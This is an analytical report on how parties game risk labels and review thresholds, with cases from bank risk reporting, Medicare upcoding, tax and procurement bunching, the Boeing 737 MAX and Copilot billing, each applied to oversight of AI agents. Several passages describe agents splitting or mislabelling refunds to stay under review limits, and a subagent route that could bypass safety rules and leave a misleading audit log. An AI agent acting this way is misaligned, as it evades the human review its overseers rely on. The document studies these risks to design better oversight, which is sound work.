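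Large American, European and Canadian banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter in 497 quarterly records between 2002 and 2013, close to the expected number. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The effect was larger at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system was under stress.

The average varied greatly over time:

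| Period | Breaches per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from accurate reports | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

In the calmer years, banks had far fewer breaches than expected, so their reported figures were, if anything, too high. Breaches may have risen in 2007–2009 because the banks' models failed in the financial crisis, just as their capital was falling. Begley and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter and for lasting differences between banks, but the models could still have failed worst at the banks that were losing the most capital.

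They therefore used a step in the penalties at the fifth breach. Regulators count a bank's breaches over the past year, and a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank has a strong reason to avoid a fifth breach but less reason to avoid a sixth, because it has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it, and the link between low capital and breaches was also stronger above the threshold. Begley and colleagues assume that the quality of a bank's model does not change sharply between four breaches and five. That seems reasonable, although a bank with more past breaches may have a somewhat worse model. Sizova also finds under-reporting of trading risk in a larger data set.

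The result suggests a weakness in penalties that rise in large steps. If an operator's fifth false label triggers a full audit, the sixth may add little to the penalty. Delay also weakens penalties. A bank that underreports its risk can hold less capital now and faces the penalty later, perhaps when capital is easier to raise. A start-up short of money could make the same choice about its agents' labels.

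### How much is honest disagreement

Much of the variation between banks' risk estimates probably has nothing to do with incentives. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks often gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives.

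The two lending studies also disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that the link between low bank capital and understatement was stronger for risky ones. Both explain their result by the way the capital requirement rises quickly at low default probabilities and more slowly at high ones. Behn and colleagues argue that a small reduction in the reported probability therefore saves the most capital for a safe borrower, while Plosser and Santos argue that a bank needs a larger reduction for a risky borrower to save the same capital. Because the same explanation fits both patterns, it is weak evidence for either. Plosser and Santos also measured differences in percentage points, which can be larger for risky borrowers because their default probabilities are higher.

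In these studies, banks understate risk less when outsiders can check it. Plosser and Santos found that the link between banks' capital and their risk estimates was weaker for borrowers with publicly traded shares, about which more information is available. Behn and colleagues found less under-reporting for the few companies in their data that had an outside credit rating, and more when the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. This suggests that risk labels for agents are more likely to drift downwards when they depend on judgement, such as whether an email is sensitive, than when they depend on a recorded amount.

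In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without weighting them by risk. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a flat oversight fee, which removes the reason to understate risk but gives operators no reason to choose safer actions.

### When a higher risk label pays more

If incentives cause these errors, paying people for high-risk labels should produce errors in the other direction. Medicare, the American government programme that mainly covers people over 65, provides a test. Members can choose a private plan, and the government pays the plan more for patients whose recorded diagnoses indicate worse health, because a single price would encourage plans to attract only healthy people. In the traditional programme, diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals.

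Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. If payment rises in proportion to the score, a plan receives $10,600 to $11,600 for a patient who would otherwise have brought in $10,000. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, reports that scores were highest in plans most closely integrated with doctors, such as those that doctors own. In these plans, the person who records the diagnosis has closer ties to the organisation that receives the payment.

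The errors therefore follow the financial incentive. Employers and banks, which pay more for high risk, report too little of it, while health plans, which receive more for it, report more than the traditional programme would. General carelessness or a universal tendency to underestimate danger wouldn't produce both results. However, the comparison is between different industries, and a roofer's job title differs from a patient's diagnosis in ways other than the direction of payment.

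Some of the extra diagnoses behind the higher scores may be real, because doctors in the traditional programme have little financial reason to record every minor condition. The 6–16% measures how much the payment system changes recording, not how many diagnoses are wrong. An agent-labelling company that earned more from high tiers might likewise report some real risks that an unpaid labeller would miss, along with some that don't exist.

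Geruso proposes giving less weight in the payment formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. An oversight tariff could do the same by basing the charge more on a refund's recorded amount than on anyone's description of its risk. But some serious risks may be hard to measure, and a tariff that ignored them would charge too little for them.

### When charging for risk made drivers safer

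In the cases so far, it was easier to change the report than the risk, but car insurance that monitors driving has led people to drive differently. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that offered new customers a device to plug into their cars. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and hard braking for up to six months. Customers received a small discount for joining, and their later premiums depended on how they drove. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

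Drivers who accept monitoring may already be safer than those who refuse, so comparing the two groups' accidents would not isolate the effect of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman instead followed the same drivers after the device came off. They compared the change in those drivers' insurance claims with the change among unmonitored customers over the same period, which allows for anything that affected both groups. Monitored drivers had 23% fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. The average driver used the device for only 142 days, and adjusting for this gives a reduction of about 30% for a full six months of monitoring.

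In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than similar unmonitored drivers. Safer driving during monitoring accounted for about nine of the 14, or 64%, and safer drivers choosing to take part accounted for the other five. The driving scores still predicted claims after monitoring ended. The best-scoring fifth of drivers then had 60% fewer claims than people who had declined monitoring, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

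Customers would have found it hard to fake the results. The device recorded their driving, so they did not have to describe it. They knew which habits counted, but not exactly how the insurer turned them into a discount. Jin and Vasserman also judged safety by liability claims rather than by the driving score, and a driver can't easily hide these claims because they involve an accident with someone else, who has a reason to report it. However, a customer could make risky trips in another car, which would lower the claims on the monitored car without making anyone safer.

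The 30% can't be credited to price alone, because the insurer also gave drivers real-time feedback, including beeps from the device when they drove badly, and people may drive more carefully when they know they are being watched. Jin and Vasserman can't separate that effect from the financial incentive. Their result also applies to volunteers, who may have found it easier to change their driving than other drivers would. Only about 10–20% of new customers completed the programme.

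For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to the drivers' monitoring device is a log the operator doesn't control, such as a payment processor's. Keeping the pricing formula secret would probably work less well than it does with drivers, because an operator could run thousands of test actions and observe the charges. Monitoring would also need to continue, because drivers' claims rose again once the device was gone, and an operator could likewise switch its agents back to riskier settings after a trial period.

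## Regulatory thresholds: bunching, splitting and self-classification

Many rules set a threshold at which the level of checking changes. Under the refund rule described earlier, a $999 refund is issued without review, while a $1,000 refund waits for a reviewer. Tax offices, labour laws and public purchasing rules use similar thresholds, and official records show how firms and public bodies behave near them. Most of these organisations are avoiding scrutiny or obligations rather than a per-check fee, so the records are better evidence of what people do at a tier boundary than of how strongly they respond to a price.

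### How to measure bunching

Bunching is the clustering of cases just below a limit, as in the Indian auditors' readings. Without a threshold, the number of cases would normally change gradually with size. To measure bunching, researchers therefore count the cases in narrow size bands, exclude the bands around the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many cases the excluded bands would have contained without the threshold. Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) describes how this method began in tax research and spread to other fields.

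Suppose a retailer sends refunds of $1,000 or more to a reviewer, and a year's log looks like this:

| Refund | Number expected from the curve | Number in the log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850–899 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| $900–949 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| $950–999 | 105 | 165 | +60 |
| $1,000–1,049 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| $1,050–1,099 | 95 | 75 | −20 |
| $1,100–1,149 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

There are 60 more refunds than expected just below the threshold and 60 fewer just above it. The curve predicts about 2.1 refunds per dollar in the band below the threshold, so 60 refunds would normally span about $29. The bunching is therefore as large as if every refund up to $29 above the threshold had moved below it. If 80 refunds were missing above the threshold and only 60 extra appeared below, the other 20 would probably be refunds that the agent never issued.

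The result depends on the curve, which is only an estimate. Many products cost $999, for example, so a retailer would see a spike there even without a review rule. A log from before the rule began would help separate the rule's effect from ordinary pricing. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues show that researchers cannot learn how strongly people respond to a tax rate from the amount of bunching unless they make assumptions about how people differ.

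Even a perfect curve could not show what happened to the 60 refunds. The agent may have paid customers $990 when it would otherwise have paid $1,040, which is a real change in the amount paid. It may have recorded $990 and paid the other $50 as an unlogged store credit. Or it may have split $1,040 into refunds of $990 and $50. Each of these removes a case above the threshold and adds one just below it. A bunching estimate can also miss splitting, because two refunds of $520 are too far below the threshold to be counted. A researcher needs a second source of data to find out what happened.

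### Spanish firms and closer tax monitoring

Since 1995 Spain's tax authority has had a special unit for firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. Firms on both sides of this limit face the same tax rates and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are more experienced. Crossing the limit therefore changes little except how closely auditors check the firm's tax returns.

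Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied the accounts of firms that reported revenue of €3–9 million between 1995 and 2007. They found clear bunching just below €6 million. Firms close to that threshold reported an average of €94,000 less than they otherwise would have, or about 1.6% of their revenue. That average includes firms that did not lower their reported revenue in response to the threshold. The firms that did lowered it by €276,000 to €520,000.

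A firm can stay below the limit by selling less or by hiding some of its sales. To separate the two, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at firms' spending on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue. Firms that cut production to stay small would be more productive than their neighbours, so they would need less of both for each euro of sales. Firms that hid sales would seem to spend too much on both. A firm that wanted to evade several taxes at once would also overstate its materials, which reduces its taxable profit and value-added tax, and understate its wages, which reduces its payroll tax. Each kind of behaviour predicts a different change in the two shares at the limit:

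| What firms just below the limit do | Materials share above the limit | Wage share above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Produce less | Higher | Higher |
| Hide sales | Lower | Lower |
| Hide sales, overstate materials and understate wages | Lower | Higher |
| **Observed** | **Lower (from almost 80% to 78%)** | **Higher (from 10% to 11%)** |

The data match the third row, so a cut in production can't be the whole explanation, though some firms may have made one. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez use the test to rule out explanations, not to measure a causal effect. Another possible explanation is that firms with many employees find it harder to hide sales, which would leave firms with low wage bills below the limit. But industries with larger workforces did not bunch noticeably less.

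Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching by the same firms below a different revenue limit, which affected their tax rate. Firms below this limit paid five percentage points less corporate tax in Spain, and the limit rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period. Firms seem to have cared more about what an auditor might find than about paying a higher rate. If operators are similar, some will avoid human review mainly because the reviewer might refuse the action, and making review free would not change their behaviour.

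Bunching was also stronger where auditors had more records to check. When a firm sells to another business, the buyer records the purchase to claim it against tax, so auditors can compare the two firms' returns. The average reduction in reported revenue was €110,000–150,000 in several industries that made less than 10% of their sales to consumers, and €60,000–70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels. Closer monitoring may have been less of a threat to restaurants, so their smaller reduction does not show that they were more honest. Similarly, a smooth distribution around an agent's review threshold could mean that nobody minds being reviewed, and strong bunching below it could mean that reviewers catch problems.

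Closer monitoring also seems to have made reports more accurate. Average taxable profit was about 5% of revenue for firms below the limit and 6% for those above it. The difference persisted well away from the limit, where bunching can't explain it.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. For most of the period from 2000 to 2015, they had to hold elections for a works council to represent staff, and set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. In tax returns, the number of firms peaks at 48 or 49 employees and then drops.

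If firms really stop hiring at 49 employees, the rules could be very expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen use a model of the French economy to estimate a loss of less than 1% of national income if wages can adjust freely and more than 5% if they can't fall.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recounted employees using social security records. Employers must declare each worker individually in these records, which determine the worker's pension and other benefits. The peak at 49 employees disappears in this data, so many firms apparently had more than 49 employees but reported 49 on the tax form.

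The size of the errors supports this explanation. Firms often miscount their staff, and about half reported too few employees even when they were well below the 50-employee threshold. Near the threshold, the share rose to about 70%. Underreporting by exactly one employee became abruptly more common among firms with 50 employees, by exactly two among firms with 51, and so on, each time bringing the reported number to 49. The pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

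Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether the tax returns might be right and the social security records wrong. In that case, random errors in the records would spread a real peak at 49 in both directions, producing a matching rise in firms that seemed to report one employee too many when the records showed 48. They found no such rise.

Firms risked little by declaring a false staff number. Tax officials generally did not use the number to calculate tax, and labour inspectors were looking for undeclared workers. The legal duty to have a works council depended instead on full-time equivalent staff, which is harder to calculate and which firms did not have to declare. Even so, declaring a false number seems to have helped firms avoid the duty in practice. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least held an election for one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared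 number reached 50, but did not jump when full-time equivalent staff reached 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalent staff had not filed an election report.

Researchers who treat the peak as a real response may therefore overestimate the cost of the rules, since many firms were growing past 50 and ignoring the rules. Someone studying an agent's refund log could make the same mistake. If the agent records large refunds as $990, customers are no worse off, but the review rule protects the retailer much less than a reader of the log would think.

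### Splitting and shrinking public contracts

Splitting is easiest to see in the individual contracts. In 2018 a Spanish public body had €49,000 to spend on supplies for one project. Contracts for goods worth more than €15,000 had to go to open tender. Officials signed six smaller contracts with the same company in under two months, including one for two ovens, one for a fridge and one for a water heater (Open Contracting Partnership, 2020). The contracts averaged about €8,200, so a search for bunching just below €15,000 might well have missed them.

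A company can also split itself. Onji (2008), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, found that large Japanese firms set up parts of their business as separate companies to qualify for value-added tax benefits meant for small firms. The practice spread quickly after Japan introduced the tax and accounted for 3.4% of the revenue lost in 1990. The nearest equivalent for agents would be an operator spreading its refunds over several accounts, which is why the agent insurance contract described earlier keeps one total for everything under common control.

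The Czech Republic provides a cleaner test because researchers can compare contracts from before and after a threshold existed. From July 2006, public bodies could choose at least five firms and invite only those to bid if the contract's expected value was below a limit, which was 20 million crowns (about $1 million) for construction. Officials estimated the value themselves before the bidding, and the final price could be higher. The estimate worked like a self-assigned risk tier, since officials could choose the bidders if they kept it below the limit.

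Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found bunching just below the new limits, more clearly in construction and services than in goods. Outsiders can often look up a market price for goods, while the right price for a building project is easier to dispute. Bunching in construction stayed at the limit even as prices rose, so it did not reflect a need for projects of one particular size.

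Where contracts bunched just below the limit, they also became about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. In construction, those firms charged about nine percentage points more, relative to the expected value, than other firms did. This looks like favouritism, but the data do not cover the quality of the work, so Palguta and Pertold could not calculate the overall loss.

US federal officials can buy from informal quotations below a dollar limit, while larger purchases require formal scoring of bids, much more paperwork and closer oversight. The limit rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal year 2011. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found a spike of contracts just below the old limit, which moved to the new one after the change. Food purchases showed no spike, as expected, since many everyday products had a much higher limit.

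Splitting does not seem to explain the spike. The spike looked almost the same among purchases where an office had bought from the supplier, or bought that type of product, only once that year. These two checks could miss an office that divided one purchase among both different suppliers and different product types. But if splitting were common, raising the limit should have reduced the number of contracts, because officials would no longer need to divide purchases of $100,000 to $150,000. In offices that had bunched heavily, the number of contracts near the limit instead rose compared with other offices.

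This suggests that officials actually bought less to stay under the limit or gave up some purchases entirely. Carril estimates that raising the limit led to more than 4,000 extra contracts a year. These contracts and the increase in the size of others were worth $546 million, or 9.1% of spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000.

Contracts that went through the full process did worse afterwards on measures such as cost overruns, delays and early termination. Carril's explanation is that most officials already wanted a good deal for the government, and the rules stopped them from using their judgement. In Carril's model, such officials handle over 82% of purchases, and the full process costs the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract, or 8.5% of a $150,000 purchase. The best limit for the government in the model is $345,000, more than twice the limit at the time.

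This figure is less certain than the bunching because it depends on the model and counts what purchases are worth to government agencies rather than to citizens. The quality measures describe how smoothly a contract ran, not how good the product was, although the two were correlated in a sample of computing contracts.

The Czech and American results can both be right, because the value of checking depends on how often people below the limit abuse it. An operator could estimate this by sending a random sample of low-tier actions to a reviewer. If the reviewer rarely found anything wrong, the operator could raise the threshold and spend less on review. But the sample would have to be large enough to catch rare, expensive mistakes. The operator would also need to sample again after raising the threshold, because a higher limit gives an agent or employee more room to misuse the lighter check.

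### Cash deposits and the ban on structuring

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer with $15,000 could try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $7,500. US law addresses this in two ways.

The first is an aggregation rule. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on the same business day are by or for the same person, it has to add them together, and it does the same for withdrawals. The rule applies whatever the customer's reason for making separate deposits. But a customer can avoid it by depositing half the money on Monday and half on Tuesday, or by using two banks if neither bank knows about the other's deposit.

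The second is a ban on *structuring*, which means dividing transactions to avoid the report. Congress made this a crime in 1986. The ban covers deposits on different days and at different banks, and it applies even if the customer earned the money legally. But prosecutors have to prove that the customer divided the money to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that they also had to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year.

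A ban based on purpose can also catch people who had nothing to hide. A shop that takes in a lot of cash may often deposit just under $10,000. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax agency had seized money for structuring, and found that most of the money came from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

Adding up actions should be simpler for agents, since software can total a month's actions as easily as a day's. Proving that a split was deliberate could be harder, because an agent can split a task by accident and its written reasoning may not show whether the threshold played any part. A rule that adds up actions regardless of motive therefore seems more useful for agents than a ban on deliberate splitting, though an operator that instructs its agent to stay under the limit would leave evidence of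 intent.

### Pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX

For the Boeing 737 MAX, a contract put a price on a higher tier of pilot training. When an airline changes from one version of an aircraft to another, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which of five levels of extra training, from A to E, its pilots need. Pilots can complete Level B on a computer, but the higher levels require training devices or a flight simulator, which cost airlines much more.

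The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the 737 MAX (*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. It contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting cited in the committee's report, Boeing staff were concerned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more pilot training, so they proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function. The minutes show that staff considered how the description would affect the tier, but not that the Southwest contract was the reason. The committee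 did conclude that financial pressure affected Boeing's decisions about training.

Boeing's own admissions are narrower. In a January 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for the training level. The pilots had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not tell the group. The FAA then chose Level B and left MCAS out of its report on training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines.

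Prosecutors also charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with fraud, alleging that he had misled the FAA and Boeing's customers to save the company money. A jury acquitted him in 2022, so the company's admission does not establish his guilt.

The FAA, not Boeing, formally set the training level, but it relied on what Boeing told it, much as a separate classifier relies on what an agent submits. A neutral labeller gives limited protection when the party that pays more if the label is high also supplies the facts. The case can't show how often this happens, because investigators looked this closely only after two crashes.

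### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets companies make some risk classifications themselves. It classifies AI systems, not individual actions. A system is normally high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. The company that supplies a high-risk system, called the provider, must manage its risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

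Article 6 contains an exception. A provider may decide that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights and meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's judgement unless someone properly reviews the result.
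- It only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. For other systems, the provider doesn't need advance approval to classify the system as not high-risk. It must write down its reasons before it sells the system, show them to a national authority on request and register the system in an EU database.

The conditions are open to interpretation. A provider of software that ranks job applicants could describe it as preparation for a recruiter's decision, even if the recruiter rarely looks past the top ten names. The provider could also split the software and sell it as several smaller tools, each with a narrow task.

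Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. If the exception saved a provider €200,000 and authorities caught 5% of false classifications, removing the expected gain would take a fine of at least €4 million, which few small companies could pay.

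Registration makes detection more likely because it shows authorities which providers have used the exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty, keeping only the written assessment, and postponing the high-risk requirements. In May 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament agreed to keep the registration duty and to apply the high-risk requirements to systems on the list from 2 December 2027. Providers therefore have little experience of using the exception under enforcement.

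Early evidence suggests that many cases will be unclear. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, classified 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not decide on about 40%. The institute was not selling these systems, so its doubts mostly reflect unclear rules. A provider that saves money with a low-risk label would probably give that label to many of the unclear systems, without saying anything plainly false.

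New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish a bias audit if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision, but employers judge for themselves whether it does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The investigators could not tell whether the others had broken the law, had decided that their tools did not count, or did not use such tools, because an employer that decides the law does not apply has nothing to publish. The EU's database should avoid part of this problem because it gives authorities a list of self-exempted systems, so they can check whether a sample of them was classified correctly.

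## What users did when cloud and agent services were billed by the unit

Providers have little experience with the EU's exception, but many companies already run AI agents under pricing plans that charge by the request, step or operation. Although these plans mostly charge for computing rather than oversight, they have tiers and thresholds, and some users have openly described how they kept their bills down.

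### One charge for a whole session

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant with an agent that can take on a task, such as fixing a bug, and edit files and run commands until it finishes. From 10 July 2025, GitHub charged one "premium request" for each such session, no matter how many files the agent changed or how hard the task was. The company advertised that customers could delegate up to 20 times as many tasks within their monthly allowance. The agent also used up minutes of server time, which still depended on how long the job took.

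Copilot's chat similarly counted only the user's prompts as requests, according to GitHub, and not the steps the agent took by itself. A $10 monthly plan included 300 premium requests, and each extra request cost $0.04, or a multiple of that for stronger models. Like other flat fees, this rewarded users for combining tasks into one prompt. At the basic rate, asking about 30 documents in separate prompts would cost $1.20, compared with $0.04 for a single prompt covering all of them.

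That example comes from a developer's blog post, incrementsofincrements' *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*. The developer was checking which software packages needed an upgrade, and noted that analysing 30 documents together counted as a single request. The post also recommends dividing a large job among *subagents*, which are further model instances started by the main agent. Cost was one motive, since subagents did not count as requests. Another was that a subagent that sees only its own part of the job is less likely to lose track of it.

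Other users put even more work into each request. In a February 2026 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one user described writing a long specification with other tools and then giving it to Copilot as a single prompt. Another said that subagents could work for days and produce tens of thousands of lines of code for 12 cents, the price of one request at triple rate. A third estimated that the input alone for 100 requests of 100,000 tokens each would cost $50 at list prices, five times the monthly subscription, though repeated input gets a discount. These accounts are unchecked and come from people who chose to post, so they show that some users packed a lot of work into each request, but not how many did.

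Users also paid to correct the agent. Each comment steering the cloud version during a session cost another request, as much as giving it a new task. The user incrementsofincrements suggested perfecting a prompt with a cheaper model first, partly to avoid spending requests on stopping and redirecting the expensive one. The Hacker News user with the long specification asked the agent to build several versions whenever a decision was unclear and leave the choice until the end. This may be efficient, but it means a person makes fewer decisions while the agent is running. Charging per prompt can therefore reduce oversight, even if the person who designed the pricing was thinking only about computing.

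### The report about subagents

Bundling was within GitHub's rules, but a public bug report in February 2026 described something closer to under-labelling. As Gallagher explains in *How VS Code Copilot Chat Premium Features Leak into Subagents*, the report alleged that a user could start a session with a model included in the plan and pass the work to a subagent running a more expensive one. Copilot would set the price by the model that started the session, so the user could avoid the higher charge without stating anything false.

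It is unclear how well this worked. According to posts collected on Hacker News, one person replied that the method failed because the tool for starting subagents could not select the expensive model. The person who filed the report said that Microsoft's security team considered billing outside its responsibilities and had asked for a public report. Copilot could also overcharge. Another user saw one prompt consume 13 requests, and a Copilot product manager replied that this sounded like a bug.

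An operator could make the same mistake with risk tiers if it classified a whole session by its opening task. "Compare three suppliers" sounds low-risk, but a subagent might later email one of them a binding order. Gallagher recommends charging for the model that actually runs, whoever or whatever started it, and logging each run. The equivalent for risk is to label each action when the agent takes it. Gallagher also warns that, beyond the billing problem, the same route could bypass safety rules attached to the first model and leave a misleading audit log.

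Copilot's billing relied partly on information from the user's own software. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that can work with Copilot, labeled each message as coming from the user or the agent, and the label affected how many requests a task used. In January 2026, a contributor proposed labeling more of OpenCode's automatic messages as the agent's (ananas-viber, 2026). Microsoft's code editor already did something similar, so the proposal appears to correct overcharging, though a developer could have changed the same label to avoid legitimate charges.

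### Why GitHub changed the charge

GitHub paused new sign-ups for several individual plans on 20 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics*. GitHub said that a handful of requests now often cost more than the monthly plan price, and that this was its own problem to solve. It had recently added weekly token limits to control long requests running in parallel. On 1 June it replaced premium requests with credits, which users spend based on the number of tokens and the model they use.

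GitHub gave two main reasons when it announced the change. A quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the rising cost of running the models. It did not mention gaming by users. Coding agents are meant for long sessions, and GitHub had encouraged customers to delegate more.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that heavy users of language models were consuming about ten times as many tokens as six months earlier. He was describing heavy users in general, not just Copilot's, and believed that few coding agents charged by the request. (Windsurf, a competitor, had dropped a similar system the month before.) Much of the growth in Copilot's costs would therefore probably have happened under any pricing system. Measuring how much per-request pricing contributed would require comparing Copilot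 users with similar people whose agents charged by the token.

Token billing removes most of the gain from bundling, because 30 documents contain the same number of tokens whether the user submits them together or separately. It can also surprise users. *Combien coûte l'IA ?* reports that some Copilot users said they had spent a month's credits in a day. Giving Copilot less work or choosing cheaper models would be a real response to the price, but these complaints don't show whether users did either.

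### Sizes the customer cannot choose

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, sets the price tier itself. Under its optional Transactional Billing, a customer pays for each complete run of an automated process. The software counts the run's "AI Steps" and assigns a size:

| Size | AI Steps |
|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10 |
| Medium | 11–30 |
| Large | 31–75 |

According to UiPath, reading a page or calling one of its language models usually counts as one step, and some simpler activities count as a fraction of a step. When a run moves from Small to Medium, the customer pays only the difference. A run that passes 75 steps starts a new billing cycle at the Small rate. Customers never choose a run's size, so they cannot under-label it, but they can still change what the software counts.

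One way to reduce a run's billed size is to use a different model. An agent that calls UiPath's models 20 times uses 20 steps, which makes the run Medium. If the customer supplies its own model, the whole run counts as one step and is Small, though the customer must pay another company for the 20 calls. This could be a sensible choice or a way to avoid metered charges, and the run would be Small in either case.

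Customers can also pay less by choosing where a process runs. They can switch Transactional Billing on for some folders, leave others under UiPath's ordinary per-component pricing, and send identical work to whichever is cheaper. When a process starts in one folder and continues in another, UiPath charges for all of it under the first folder's pricing, so the price depends on where the work began, as in the Copilot report.

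The size limits also mean that users can save money by splitting or combining runs. Let *s* be the price of a Small run and *m* the price of a Medium one, and suppose that splitting or combining work adds no steps. Splitting a 20-step run into two 10-step runs saves money if 2*s* < *m*, and combining three 10-step runs into one 30-step run saves money if *m* < 3*s*. No positive prices remove both incentives, because *m* would have to be at most 2*s* and at least 3*s*. If a Small run costs $1 and a Medium run costs $2.50, both methods save 50 cents.

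Steps used during a retry count towards the size of the original run, so an unreliable agent costs its operator more. This is the opposite of Chen's example, in which an agent with broken output looks cheap to insure. But billing by the step can also discourage operators from checking an agent's work. If an operator adds a model call to check each step of a 10-step run, the run has 20 steps and becomes Medium, so the operator pays more for making the same process safer.

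UiPath's rules show which incentives exist but not how customers respond to them. Run size is also a poor measure of risk. An agent that reads 40 pages and writes a summary completes a Large run, while one that calls a model three times and approves a $1 million payment completes a Small one.

### Correct labels with the wrong prices

On Ethereum, a public network best known for its cryptocurrency, users cannot get a lower price by misdescribing an operation. Thousands of computers run the same small programs and keep the same records. Each basic operation, such as adding two numbers or reading an account balance, has a fixed price in units called *gas*. A program's code determines which operations the computers carry out, and whoever sends the transaction pays the sum of their prices. The network groups transactions into blocks, each with a gas limit that should keep the work manageable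 for every computer.

This is close to the tariff that economic theory recommends, because the total charge is the sum of the charges for each operation. It works only if each operation's price reflects the work it causes. Adding two numbers takes almost no time, but reading an account can mean searching a disk. The Ethereum Foundation (2021), which supports the network's development, explains that finding one account takes eight or nine database lookups, each of which may take several disk operations. The accounts are in effectively random order, which is the hardest case for a database.

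In 2016 attackers exploited Ethereum operations that were priced too low for the work they caused. Ethereum Foundation's *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* describes one method that still worked after developers had fixed the worst software bugs, which was to send transactions that accessed a large number of accounts. Every operation was valid and the attacker paid the listed price, but the other computers had to do far more work than that price covered. On 22 September the Ethereum Foundation (2016) suggested a price of at least 500 gas for operations that read accounts.

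By mid-October, ordinary users were struggling to get their transactions processed. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) advised the operators who assemble blocks to temporarily lower the limit to 500,000 gas, and announced permanent price changes. *Long-term gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations to mitigate transaction spam attacks*, the specification by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (username vbuterin), raised the price of checking the size of another program's code to 700 gas. A block limited to 500,000 gas could then contain at most 714 of these checks. A second update was to remove the empty accounts that the attacks had created.

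The new prices also became outdated, because Ethereum's records kept growing and the same operation took more work each year. *EIP-1884* (Swende, 2019) proposed another round of increases less than three years after the first, warning that attackers could fill blocks with underpriced operations. The later Ethereum Foundation note concludes that the earlier increases had probably been too small.

A table of risk tiers can become outdated in a similar way even if every label is correct. Suppose a retailer puts changes of delivery address in the low tier because mistakes are easy to reverse. Criminals then find they can persuade its agent to redirect expensive parcels. The agent still labels each change correctly, but the low tier no longer provides enough checking. An honest operator trying to save money could cause a milder version of the problem by designing its agents to rely on risky actions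 that happen to be cheap.

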